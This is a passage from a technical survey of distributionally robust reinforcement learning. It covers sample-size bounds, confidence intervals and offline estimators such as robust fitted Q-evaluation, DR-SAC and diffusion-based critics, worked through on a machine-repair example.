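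Yang and colleagues replaced it with a polynomial, at the price of a dependence on $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. One can see why no exponential is needed by looking at relative errors. The ratio of the estimated $Z_\eta$ to the true one is a weighted average of the ratios $\hat P(s')/P(s')$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, whatever the values and the temperature. A next state with probability $p$ appears about $np$ times in $n$ draws, give or take $\sqrt{np}$, which is a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. The rarest next state therefore determines the error. The best temperature is at most $1/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, and multiplying by this and by the factor for error propagation gives

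$$|\hat V - V| \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}}$$

up to constants and logarithms, once $n$ is large enough for even the rarest next state to appear several times.

The bounds of Yang and colleagues are somewhat larger than this. Up to logarithms, they require the following number of samples for each state and action to learn a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

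| Set | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $\dfrac{S(2+\rho)^2}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Chi-square | $\dfrac{S(1+\rho)^2}{(\sqrt{1+\rho}-1)^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| KL | $\dfrac{S}{p_{\min}^2\,\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |

The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so an $L_1$ radius of 0.2 is a total variation radius of 0.1. These results also cover evaluation because the proof bounds the largest evaluation error over all policies. The loss from using the learned policy is at most twice that error.

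All three requirements go to infinity as the radius goes to zero, although at a radius of zero the problem is ordinary evaluation. Yang and colleagues trace this to their method of proof, which has to control the error over the whole range of possible dual variables, and that range grows without limit as the radius shrinks. For very small radii, they suggest using the bound for ordinary evaluation and adding the largest difference the radius could make to the value.

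The bounds are also far too loose to serve as error bars. For the machine with two actions (service or no service), with 10,000 samples per state and action and a total variation radius of 0.1, the explicit $L_1$ formula limits the loss to about 125 with 95% confidence, but no policy for this machine can be worth more than 10.

### Confidence intervals

For error bars, the asymptotic results are more useful. Yang and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate for a fixed policy is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For independent samples, their matrix formula for the variance amounts to

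$$\sigma^2 = \sum_x m(x)^2\,\lambda(x)^2,$$

where $m(x)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $x$ under the worst-case kernel, and $\lambda(x)/\sqrt n$ is the standard deviation of the one-step error there.

With a total variation radius of 0.1, a machine that starts out working spends 7.19 discounted days working and 2.81 broken. The one-step terms are 0.42 and 0.70, so $\sigma$ is 3.62. With 10,000 transitions per state, a 95% interval extends 0.07 on either side of the estimate, a third of the margin from the finite-sample bound.

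The optimal robust value is also asymptotically normal for state-action rectangular sets, provided that no two actions tie in any state. With enough data, the plug-in procedure then picks the same policy as it would with perfect knowledge, so the only remaining error comes from evaluating that policy. For state rectangular sets based on $L_1$ distance, the proof of normality fails even for a fixed policy, because the robust Bellman operator is not differentiable everywhere.

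They tested the 95% intervals for the optimal robust value on randomly generated decision processes with 20 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 repetitions in which the interval contained the true value:

| Samples per state and action | Radius | $L_1$ | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 84.0 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 54.9 | 13.6 |
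| 10 | 1.0 | 83.2 | 50.1 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

With 1,000 samples, the intervals work as intended, although the chi-square and KL coverage figures are identical at all three radii, which is odd because the KL intervals are 17% to 42% longer. With 10 samples, the intervals are unreliable, and those for KL sets with a large radius almost never contain the true value. Ten draws can include at most 10 of the 20 possible next states, and the KL worst case depends heavily on rare, bad states that may be missing from the sample. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value out of 10 biases the estimate further upward. In a smaller test with five states, five actions and state-rectangular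 sets, KL intervals at a radius of 0.1 contained the true value 86.6% of the time even with 10 samples.

The intervals grew longer as the radius increased. At 1,000 samples, the average length for $L_1$ sets rose from 0.0037 at a radius of 0.1 to 0.0093 at a radius of 1.0, probably because a strong adversary keeps sending the process to the same few bad states. The variance formula squares the discounted visits to each state, so 10 visits to one state contribute 100 times that state's one-step variance. Spreading those 10 visits evenly over 20 states contributes only 5 times a typical state's one-step variance, because independent errors partly cancel.

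### How many samples each distance needs

The sharpest results are for learning a near-optimal robust policy rather than estimating the robust value of a given one. Chen and colleagues collect bounds on the number of samples this takes with a simulator that supplies as many independent next states as desired for any state and action. Their criterion is how far the learned policy's robust value falls below the optimum.

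Before these results, it was unclear whether robustness made learning harder or easier. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound for total variation required $S/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the ordinary problem, and they said they didn't know whether this factor was fundamental. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every earlier upper bound was above the ordinary requirement and every lower bound was at or below it, which left both possibilities open. Their bounds removed the extra factor of $S$ and settled the question for total variation. Chen and colleagues' newer chi-square bound is tighter for small radii, where the 2023 bound still required $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the ordinary sample size.

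Ignoring constants and logarithms, and for small enough $\varepsilon$, the sufficient numbers of samples are:

| Problem | Samples per state and action | With $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^6/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | $\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ | $5\times 10^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | $\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | $10^8/\varepsilon^2$ |

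At a discount factor of 0.99, the total variation problem needs about a twentieth as many samples as the ordinary one, and the chi-square problem needs about 100 times as many. No method can do substantially better at these radii, because matching lower bounds hold for the hardest problems. For chi-square radii between $(1-\gamma)^2$ and 1, the upper and lower bounds differ. At a radius of 0.01, for example, the lower bound is twice the ordinary requirement and the upper bound is 11 times the ordinary requirement.

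### Why the distances differ

Both effects are visible in a single Bellman update. Take a machine that nobody repairs. It earns 1 per day until it breaks, which happens with nominal probability $x$, and nothing afterwards. If $q$ is the worst-case probability of a breakdown, the robust value is $1/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. With $n$ recorded days, the standard error of the plug-in estimate is approximately

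$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}} \;\times\; \frac{dq}{dx} \;\times\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma(1-q))^2}.$$

The square root is the sampling error in $x$. The derivative is the amplification, which measures how much the worst-case probability changes when the estimate of $x$ changes slightly. The last factor converts an error in $q$ into an error in the value. A general lower bound by Yang and colleagues has the same components and also comes from a two-state process with a single action.

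Under total variation, $q = x + \rho$ and the amplification is 1. Under chi-square, $q = x + \sqrt{\rho\,x(1-x)}$, and the square root makes $q$ very sensitive to $x$ when breakdowns are rare. At a discount factor of 0.99, this leads to the following sample sizes:

| Nominal chance of a breakdown | Set | Worst-case chance | Amplification | Value | Days for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
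| 0.01 | None | 0.01 | 1 | 50.3 | 61,900 |
| 0.01 | Total variation, 0.2 | 0.21 | 1 | 4.59 | 4 |
| 0.01 | Chi-square, 1 | 0.109 | 5.9 | 8.45 | 1,730 |
| 0.0001 | None | 0.0001 | 1 | 99.0 | 9,420 |
| 0.0001 | Total variation, 0.2 | 0.2001 | 1 | 4.81 | Under 1 |
| 0.0001 | Chi-square, 1 | 0.0101 | 51 | 50.0 | 1,590,000 |

The tiny numbers for total variation lie outside the range where a normal approximation makes sense, but they are small for a real reason. An adversary who adds 0.2 to the machine's daily probability of breaking reduces its value to at most about 4.8, and it hardly matters whether the nominal probability is 0.01 or 0.0001.

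Whether a chi-square set makes estimation harder depends on the breakdown chance. With a chance of 0.01, estimating the robust value takes far fewer records than estimating the ordinary one, because the worst case shortens the machine's life enough to more than offset the amplification of errors. With a chance of 0.0001, the machine still lasts about 100 days in the worst case, comparable to the effective horizon, so errors in $q$ still have a large effect on the value. These errors are also 51 times as large as the errors in $x$, so the analyst needs about 170 times as many records as for the ordinary value.

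The total variation effect carries over to larger problems. Let $R$ again be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values, and assume that every state is a permitted destination. From any state, the adversary may send the process to the worst state with probability $\rho$ and otherwise follow the nominal kernel. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best state can therefore exceed the worst by at most $1 + \gamma(1-\rho)R$. Solving for $R$ gives

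$$R \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 100 for a radius of zero and 4.8 for a radius of 0.2. An error in the transition probabilities has little effect on the estimated value when all next states have nearly the same value. This is why Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to the smaller range of the robust value function. The saving is only a factor of 20 on the hardest problems, much less than for the machine without repairs, because the process can keep returning to the states where errors arise for the whole effective horizon.

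Substituting the limit on $R$ into the finite-sample bound above gives a required sample size of order $R^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ for evaluating a fixed policy, or about $2.3\times10^5/\varepsilon^2$. This estimate is cruder than the sharp result but still about a quarter of the ordinary requirement.

The saving partly reflects scale, since $\varepsilon$ is an absolute error. An error of 1 may be acceptable when values range up to 100, but not when the values of the best and worst states are less than 5 apart. The comparison also concerns the hardest problem in each class, so it does not predict the result for a particular problem. In the simulations, for example, the intervals lengthened.

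### Historical data with gaps

A simulator supplies the same number of samples for every state and action, whereas historical records contain each state-action pair only as often as the behaviour policy visited it. Yang and colleagues extend their bounds to such records by replacing the number of state-action pairs in the total sample size with $1/\nu_{\min}$, where $\nu_{\min}$ is the share of the records that belongs to the rarest recorded pair. A pair that makes up 0.1% of 10,000 records has only 10 samples, and the KL intervals in the simulations mostly failed at that sample size.

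Requiring good data on every pair is excessive when the policy visits only some of them. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, by Shi and Chi, asks only for coverage of the pairs that the optimal robust policy visits under some kernel in the uncertainty set. Its measure of coverage is

$$C_{\mathrm{rob}} = \max_{s,a,\;P \in \mathcal P}\; \frac{\min\{d^P(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_b(s,a)},$$

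where $d^P(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on a pair under kernel $P$, and $d_b(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the records. A large value means that the policy may often need a pair on which there are few data. The cap at $1/S$ keeps a frequently visited state from demanding an equally large share of the records.

For evaluation, the natural counterpart uses the visits of the policy being evaluated. Suppose only 5% of the machine's records start from the broken state. Under the nominal kernel, a machine that starts in the working state spends 14% of its discounted time broken, so the coefficient is 0.14/0.05 = 2.8. With a KL radius of 0.0444, the worst case raises that share to 30% and the coefficient to 6.0. Records that cover the old hall reasonably well can therefore contain few transitions from states the policy visits often in the worst case.

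Shi and Chi prove that a near-optimal policy under a KL set requires a total of at most

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C_{\mathrm{rob}}}{p_{\min}\,\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

records, up to logarithms. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability along the optimal robust policy, not in the whole kernel. It enters to the first power, as in the relative-error argument above, where Yang and colleagues had the square. If the rarest relevant transition has a probability of 0.001, this alone cuts the requirement by a factor of 1,000.

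The remaining factor of $1/p_{\min}$ can't be removed for radii close to $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where Shi and Chi construct problems in which every method needs a number of records proportional to $1/p_{\min}$. For radii below about $(1-\gamma)/20$, their lower bound doesn't contain $p_{\min}$, and learning is at least as hard as in the ordinary problem.

Policy evaluation has the same dependence. Suppose the working machine breaks with probability 0.001 and the KL radius is 0.5. The worst case raises the probability of a breakdown to 0.13 and multiplies a small error in the nominal probability by about 25. As with a single decision, the danger cannot be detected from records that contain no breakdowns, so the bound applies only above a minimum sample size, of order $1/p_{\min}$ divided by the share of the rarest recorded state-action pair.

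### Lowering the estimate where data are sparse

Shi and Chi guard against optimism by subtracting a penalty $b(s,a)$ from each state-action value at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \rho}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')V(s') - b(s,a),\; 0\right\}.$$

Up to small correction terms, the penalty is

$$b(s,a) = \min\left\{\frac{c}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\hat p_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

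where $c$ is a constant, $L$ a logarithmic term and $\hat p_{\min}(s,a)$ the smallest positive frequency observed after the pair. Apart from $c$ and $L$, the first expression is the largest possible temperature multiplied by the relative error of the rarest next state, so the penalty is a bound on the one-step error. For a pair that never occurs in the records, the penalty is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the pair gets a value of zero. Unlike the combined radius, the penalty leaves the uncertainty set unchanged.

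Shi and Chi take the maximum of $Q$ over actions to find a policy. Replacing the maximum with an average over a given policy's actions can evaluate that policy. If the penalty exceeds the one-step error for every state-action pair, each update is no larger than the true robust Bellman update, so the final estimate is a lower bound on the robust value.

That lower bound can be very low. For the machine with a KL radius of 0.0444 and a million transitions from each state, setting both $c$ and $L$ to 1, a choice that favors the method, gives penalties of 0.71 for the working state and 0.32 for the broken one. These penalties apply every day and reduce the value from 6.98 to about 1. The penalty was designed for choosing between actions, where it only has to make actions with little data unattractive. A fixed policy's value can be known much more accurately than the penalty suggests.

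Shi and Chi tested the method on the gambler's problem, in which a player with a balance between 0 and 50 bets on coin flips and wins by reaching 50. The nominal probability of heads was 0.6 and the KL radius was 0.1. With 100 samples for each balance, bet and time step, the policy learned with the penalty had a smaller shortfall in robust value than the one learned without it, from every starting balance. More samples reduced the shortfall of both policies. The penalty also helped when the data were whole games played with random bets, particularly when there were few games.

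In the main test, every bet had the same number of samples, so the benefit came from caution about noisy estimates rather than about gaps in coverage. On FrozenLake, by contrast, evenly spread data removed the advantage of a cautious method. The records of random play are closer to real historical data, but a random policy still tries every permitted bet.

When the data are records of whole games, the transitions within one game depend on each other, but the bounds assume independent samples. Shi and Chi split the games into two halves and use the counts in one half to determine how many transitions to keep from the other, which makes the kept transitions behave like independent draws. As a result, at least half of the records are not used to compute the frequencies.

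## Estimation without a table of transition frequencies

The plug-in estimate needs several recorded transitions from each state and action. If a machine's state consists of its temperature, vibration and oil pressure, each measured to several decimals, hardly any state appears twice in the records, so almost every row of the frequency table puts probability 1 on a single next state. A KL, chi-square or density-ratio set of any radius around such a row contains only the row itself, so the adversary has no choice, as with a deterministic simulator.

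In large state spaces, ordinary evaluation fits a function, often a neural network, instead of filling in a table. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be its average over the policy's actions. In fitted Q-evaluation, the analyst starts from $V = 0$, computes the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ for every record, fits $Q$ to these targets by least squares, and repeats with the new $V$. One next state per record is enough because regression recovers the average of noisy targets, and that average, for a given state and action, is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Robust evaluation is harder because its targets must average to a worst-case expectation.

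### The bias of a sampled worst case

In the earlier machine example, a working machine breaks with probability $x$. An estimate computed from one sampled next state can take only two values, $f_w$ if the machine keeps working and $f_b$ if it breaks, so its average is $(1-x)f_w + x f_b$, which is linear in $x$. Under a chi-square set, the worst case raises the breakdown probability to $x + \sqrt{\rho\,x(1-x)}$, which is not linear, so no choice of $f_w$ and $f_b$ makes the average correct for every $x$. Sampling a fixed number $m$ of next states doesn't help, because the average of any such estimate is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $m$, and the square root isn't a polynomial.

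The bias can be large. With $x = 0.1$ and a radius of 0.111, the worst case adds 0.1 to the breakdown probability. Using observed frequencies in the same formula adds an average of 0 with one sampled next state, 0.030 with two, 0.051 with four and 0.070 with eight. The estimated robust value is therefore too high, like the plug-in estimate when data are scarce.

Liu and coauthors removed this bias in 2022 with multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates the limit of such a sequence from a finite number of draws. In the example, going from one next state to two adds 0.030, going from two to four adds 0.021, and the later corrections bring the total to 0.1. The method picks one correction at random, number $k$ with probability $p_k$, and draws $2^{k+1}$ next states, counting from $k=0$. It computes the worst-case expectation from all of them, subtracts the average of the worst-case expectations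 from the two halves, divides the difference by $p_k$, and adds the result to an estimate from a single draw. Dividing by $p_k$ makes up for the corrections that were not picked, so the estimate is correct on average. All the draws must come from the same state and action, which requires a simulator.

Liang and coauthors (2024) instead learn from a single trajectory. For each state-action pair, they keep running estimates of the expectations in the dual form and update them at every visit, faster than the values change. Averaging over visits replaces the repeated draws. But Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *DR-SAC* that such methods need either a simulator or repeated visits to the same state-action pair, and an offline dataset with continuous states provides neither.

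### Robust fitted Q-evaluation

The obstacle depends on the uncertainty set. The KL dual form takes the logarithm of an expectation, and the chi-square dual form takes the square root of one. For total variation and density-ratio sets, the dual form is an ordinary expectation once its extra number is fixed. If the analyst knew the right number for each state and action, a single next state would give an unbiased target. In 2022, Panaganti and coauthors used this property for total variation sets in robust fitted Q-iteration, a method for finding good policies. Bennett and colleagues use it for density-ratio sets to evaluate a given policy.

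Their data are independent records $(s,a,r,s')$, and they assume that the rewards and the distribution of starting states are known. Writing the CVaR in the worst-case expectation in its dual form gives the target

$$y = r + \gamma\left\{\frac{V(s')}{\Lambda} + \left(1-\frac1\Lambda\right)\Big[b(s,a) - (1+\Lambda)\max\big(b(s,a)-V(s'),\,0\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

The best $b(s,a)$ is a quantile, the threshold below which the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of next-state values lie.

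For the machine with $\Lambda = 2$, the robust values are 6.44 from working and 4.46 from broken. The worst third of outcomes for a working machine includes some in which it keeps working, so the threshold is 6.44. A record in which the machine keeps working has the target 6.792. A record of a breakdown has the target 3.228, compared with an ordinary target of 5.01 computed from the same values. The formula lowers the breakdown target by just enough that the average target, $0.9 \times 6.792 + 0.1 \times 3.228 = 6.436$, is the robust value from working.

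The full procedure starts from $V = 0$ and uses a fresh part of the data in each round:

1. On half of that part, fit the threshold $b(s,a)$ by quantile regression.
2. On the other half, compute the targets $y$ and fit $Q$ to them by least squares.
3. Average $Q$ over the policy's actions to get $V$ for the next round.

Quantile regression differs from least squares only in its loss function, which here penalises an overestimate $\Lambda$ times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes the fit down to the required quantile. The method does not need repeated states, because the fitted function pools records from similar states and actions.

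Errors in the threshold do little harm. The correct threshold maximises the average target, and near a smooth maximum a small error lowers the average only in proportion to its square. Bennett and colleagues multiply all values by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, they prove that after $M$ rounds the error is at most a constant times

$$\gamma^M + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n + e_b^2\right),$$

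where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error of the regression, $e_b$ is the largest error in the threshold, and $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the worst-case kernel. The proof assumes completeness, meaning that the robust Bellman update of any function the analyst could fit is itself a function the analyst could fit. Without this assumption, fitted Q-evaluation can diverge or settle on wrong values.

In robust fitted Q-evaluation, the regression error carries over in full to the value estimate. This error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for a linear model, but for a very flexible one it may shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times the data. The method also doesn't provide a standard error. Fixing both problems requires estimating how often the policy visits each state in the worst case.

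### Visits under the worst-case kernel

When next-state values vary continuously, the worst-case kernel multiplies the probability of each next state by $\Lambda$ if its value is at or below the threshold and by $1/\Lambda$ otherwise. The analyst can therefore attach a factor $\xi$, equal to $\Lambda$ or $1/\Lambda$, to each recorded transition.

Let $w(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the policy spends on a pair under the worst-case kernel, divided by the pair's share of the records. For any function $f$,

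$$\mathbb{E}[w(s,a)f(s,a)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,\pi)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s,a)\,\xi\,f(s',\pi)],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions. The equation is an accounting identity: time spent in a state comes either from starting there or from arriving from another state. Nobody can check it for every $f$, so Bennett and colleagues choose the $w$ for which the largest violation over a broad class of functions is smallest. In their experiments, $w$ is a neural network, and they add test functions one at a time, each chosen to violate the equation as much as possible. Errors in $V$ or in the threshold give some transitions the wrong factor, and the bound on the error in $w$ grows in proportion.

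The weights also show a coverage problem that ordinary evaluation doesn't have. If the evaluated policy produced the records, ordinary evaluation can average the observed returns, but in the worst case the same policy visits states with different frequencies. In a long record of daily service, the machine is broken on 17% of days. Under the worst-case kernel for $\Lambda = 2$, a machine that starts out working spends 36% of its discounted time broken, so $w$ is 2.1 for the broken state and 0.77 for the working one.

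In larger models the gap can be far wider. If the worst-case kernel doubles the probability of each bad transition, a run of ten becomes 1,024 times as likely. A run that happens about once in 100,000 attempts in the nominal environment then happens about once in 100 in the worst case. The robust value depends heavily on the rewards that follow the run, but 100,000 recorded attempts contain only about one example. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can widen the gap further, because their worst-case kernels may lead to states that the policy would never reach in the nominal environment, no matter how much data is recorded.

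### Combining the estimates

The final estimator starts from the value given by robust fitted Q-evaluation and adds a correction:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_0)] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(s_i,a_i)\big(y_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

The correction measures how far the targets lie above or below the fitted function, with more weight on states that matter in the worst case. Bennett and colleagues split the data into several parts and compute the correction on each part using functions fitted to the others. This procedure, called cross-fitting, keeps the functions from adapting to noise in the records used to correct them.

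Suppose the fitted value of the working state is 6.94, which is 0.5 too high, and everything else is correct. The targets from the working state then fall short of the fitted value by 0.14 on average, and those from the broken state exceed it by 0.1125. The correction is

$$10 \times (0.644 \times (-0.14) + 0.356 \times 0.1125) = -0.50,$$

which restores the correct 6.44. If the weight on the working state is also 10% too large, the correction is −0.59 and the estimate is 0.09 too low. Halving both mistakes reduces this error to about 0.02, a quarter of its previous size.

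Bennett and colleagues call the estimator orthogonal because small errors in the fitted functions affect it only through products and squares. An error in $\hat Q$ cancels when $\hat w$ satisfies the accounting identity, and an error in $\hat w$ multiplies differences that average to zero when $\hat Q$ is correct. If both are wrong, the product of their errors remains. An error in the threshold matters only through its square, as before. Errors in $\hat V$ and $\hat b$ can also put a next state on the wrong side of the threshold, but only if its value is close to the threshold. Few next states are that close, and misplacing one changes the target only slightly, so this effect is also of the order of a squared error.

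The total error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + e_w e_Q + \bar e_Q^{\,2} + \bar e_b^{\,2},$$

where $e$ denotes a root-mean-square error and $\bar e$ a largest error. The corresponding bound for ordinary evaluation has only the first two terms, so there a correct $w$ makes up for any error in $Q$. In the robust case it doesn't, because $Q$ also determines which next states count as the worst.

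Normal confidence intervals are valid when all the fitted functions converge, the product $e_w e_Q$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest errors in $Q$ and $b$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The weights must also be bounded, and next-state values must be continuously distributed near the threshold. For discrete values, such as those of the two-state machine, a discrete form of CVaR can replace this last condition. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the $n$ weighted terms, including the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, divided by $\sqrt n$. Without further assumptions about the data, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

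For the machine with 10,000 records of daily service, the standard error is 0.085, compared with 0.047 for the nominal value. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from an estimate of 6.44 gives a 95% lower bound of 6.30. This bound allows for both sampling error and any shift within the density-ratio limit of 2.

### Errors that leave a valid bound

Some errors remain no matter how much data is collected, for instance because the model for the threshold is too simple. Bennett and colleagues identify two cases in which, even with such errors, the estimate converges to a number no higher than the robust value.

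If $\hat Q$ is correct and the weights are nonnegative, the correction is zero or negative even when the threshold and the weights are both wrong, because a wrong threshold can only lower the average target.

In the other case, $\hat Q$ is wrong but exactly solves the Bellman-type equation for the wrong threshold. Suppose quantile regression returned the value of the broken state as the threshold for the working machine. Solving the equations with this threshold gives 3.96 instead of 6.44. The correction is zero on average whatever the weights, so the estimate stays at 3.96, which is a valid but very loose bound.

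Neither result covers the case where a poor regression fit makes $\hat Q$ too high. If the weights are also poor, the estimate can exceed the robust value.

### Simulations with a known worst case

Researchers can rarely check a robust estimate, because computing the true robust value can be intractable even with a simulator. Bennett and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a control problem whose state is a single number between 0 and 5. The reward is highest at 0, and one of the two actions tends to move the state towards 0 but carries a small penalty. Lower states are always better, so the worst-case kernel always shifts probability towards the highest next states, and simulating it gives the true robust value.

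The evaluated policy uses the control action in states of 2 and above. The behaviour policy switched at 1.5 and departed from its own rule 5% of the time. Each of the ten repetitions had 20,000 records, half for fitting the functions and half for the final estimates. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths, for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| $\Lambda$ | Robust fitted Q-evaluation | Weights alone | Combined estimator |
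|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 2.722 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 4.053 | 3.584 | 3.244 |
| 4 | 9.799 | 13.862 | 8.721 |
| 8 | 6.247 | 52.643 | 5.713 |

The combined estimator had the lowest error every time. Without a shift, its error was about one-fiftieth that of fitted Q-evaluation. With a shift, its advantage was only 9% to 20%, which is small relative to the variation between repetitions.

At $\Lambda = 2$, the typical error of the combined estimator was 0.057, about 25 times its error without a shift. The squared error averaged 0.0032 across repetitions, with a standard deviation of only 0.0006, which suggests that most of the error was bias. Bennett and colleagues report that all the estimates were valid lower bounds, so the bias was at least in the safe direction. But a two-sided normal interval around such an estimate could easily miss the true value, and they don't report how often their intervals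 contained it. They also fitted the functions five times in each repetition and kept the 80th percentile of the five estimates, because poor fits tended to give values that were too low. The theory behind the intervals doesn't account for this selection.

A second test evaluated a treatment policy in a sepsis simulator with 46 patient measurements and 24 possible treatments. Without a shift, the true value was 0.532, and the median over five fits was 0.532 for the combined estimator, 0.546 for robust fitted Q-evaluation and 0.386 for the weights alone. For $\Lambda = 2$, the medians were 0.515, 0.454 and 0.534, respectively, and the true value is unknown. The two estimates from the weights alone can't both be right, because a larger uncertainty set never raises the robust value.

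### DR-SAC

An actor-critic algorithm alternates between improving a policy (the actor) and estimating its value with a critic. If the actor is held fixed, the critic estimates the value of that policy. The DR-SAC algorithm of Cui and colleagues learns from offline data with continuous actions and uses KL sets. Its critic adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the policy's actions, so it estimates the robust value defined here only if the bonus is zero.

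DR-SAC generates the repeated next states that the data lack. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that produces random samples resembling its training data, to model the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. For each recorded state-action pair, the autoencoder generates several next states, and the critic's target uses the KL dual form with averages over them. A second network supplies the temperature for each pair. Training this way took less than 2% of the time needed by a version that searches for each temperature separately, with comparable results.

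Several approximations affect the critic's estimate, in different directions. Generating too few next states makes it too high on average, as in the chi-square example. A suboptimal temperature makes it too low, because the dual form is a maximum over temperatures. The algorithm also trains several critics and uses the lowest of their values, which lowers the estimate further. Errors in the autoencoder can make the estimate too high or too low, and generating more samples from it doesn't remove them.

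Cui and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and exact updates, repeatedly applying their robust Bellman operator converges to the robust value of a fixed policy, including the bonus. Alternating this evaluation with policy improvement converges to the best robust policy. They also prove that training one temperature function for the whole dataset adds no error if the function can take any form. The convergence results do not cover the practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and continuous actions.

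The main experiments measured the average reward of learned policies in five simulated control tasks after the simulator was changed. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, DR-SAC earned about 240 after a 20% change in engine power, while every other method earned less than 180. After a 30% reduction, it earned 9.8 times as much as the ordinary algorithm it builds on. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of a joint changed by up to 50%, while the ordinary algorithm fell below 5,950. DR-SAC took 4 to 36 minutes to train on the three tasks with published times, compared with 93 to 238 minutes for robust fitted Q-iteration.

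These are good results for the policies, but they don't show that the critic's values are accurate. A critic that overstated every value by the same amount would lead to the same policy. Rewards in a changed simulator could expose some errors. If the changed kernel is in the uncertainty set, the policy's robust value can't exceed its expected return under that kernel, so a critic's estimate above that return, measured the same way, is too high. But an estimate below that return may also be too high, because the worst-case kernel could be much worse than the changes tested.

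The uncertainty set is also poorly matched to some of the tests. In their standard form, simulators such as HalfCheetah are deterministic apart from the starting state, so the exact robust value under a KL set equals the nominal value at any radius. If DR-SAC's critic estimates a value below the nominal one there, the difference must come from approximations such as the spread of the autoencoder's samples. This may well produce sturdier policies, but the radius no longer describes how large a shift the policy can withstand.

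### An actor-critic method for four distances

Huang and colleagues' method covers Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square sets with continuous states and actions. It also generates next states, but with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They fit this model once to offline records and then leave it unchanged. For each state-action pair in the critic's data, they draw $m$ next states from the model and solve the dual form for those draws.

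The critic's targets depend on the function being fitted, so minimising the squared error directly would favour functions whose targets vary little, whether or not they are correct. Huang and colleagues therefore fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its squared error, which cancels the variance of the targets. Computing a worst case from finitely many draws still introduces bias, which their bounds include.

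Each round also requires $n$ new transitions collected under the current policy in the nominal environment, so the method can't work from historical data alone. The critic uses the states and actions from these transitions but takes the next states from the diffusion model.

Huang and colleagues bound the critic's mean squared error over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits. Ignoring logarithms and errors from the generated next states, the bound shrinks as

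$$n^{-2/(d+2)} \text{ for chi-square}, \qquad n^{-4/[(d+2)(d_x+2)]} \text{ for the other three distances},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $d$ is the number of state and action variables together. With three state variables and one action variable, halving the typical error takes 64 times the data for chi-square and about 33,000 times for the others.

The difference comes from coverage under the worst-case kernel. A critic that is accurate on average can still have a narrow spike of error. If the error can't change abruptly between neighbouring states, a spike of height $h$ covers a volume of about $h^{d_x}$ and adds about $h^{d_x+2}$ to the mean squared error. A small average error therefore still permits a fairly high spike, and a total variation or Wasserstein adversary can send the process to it. A chi-square set limits how much probability the adversary can concentrate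 in a small region.

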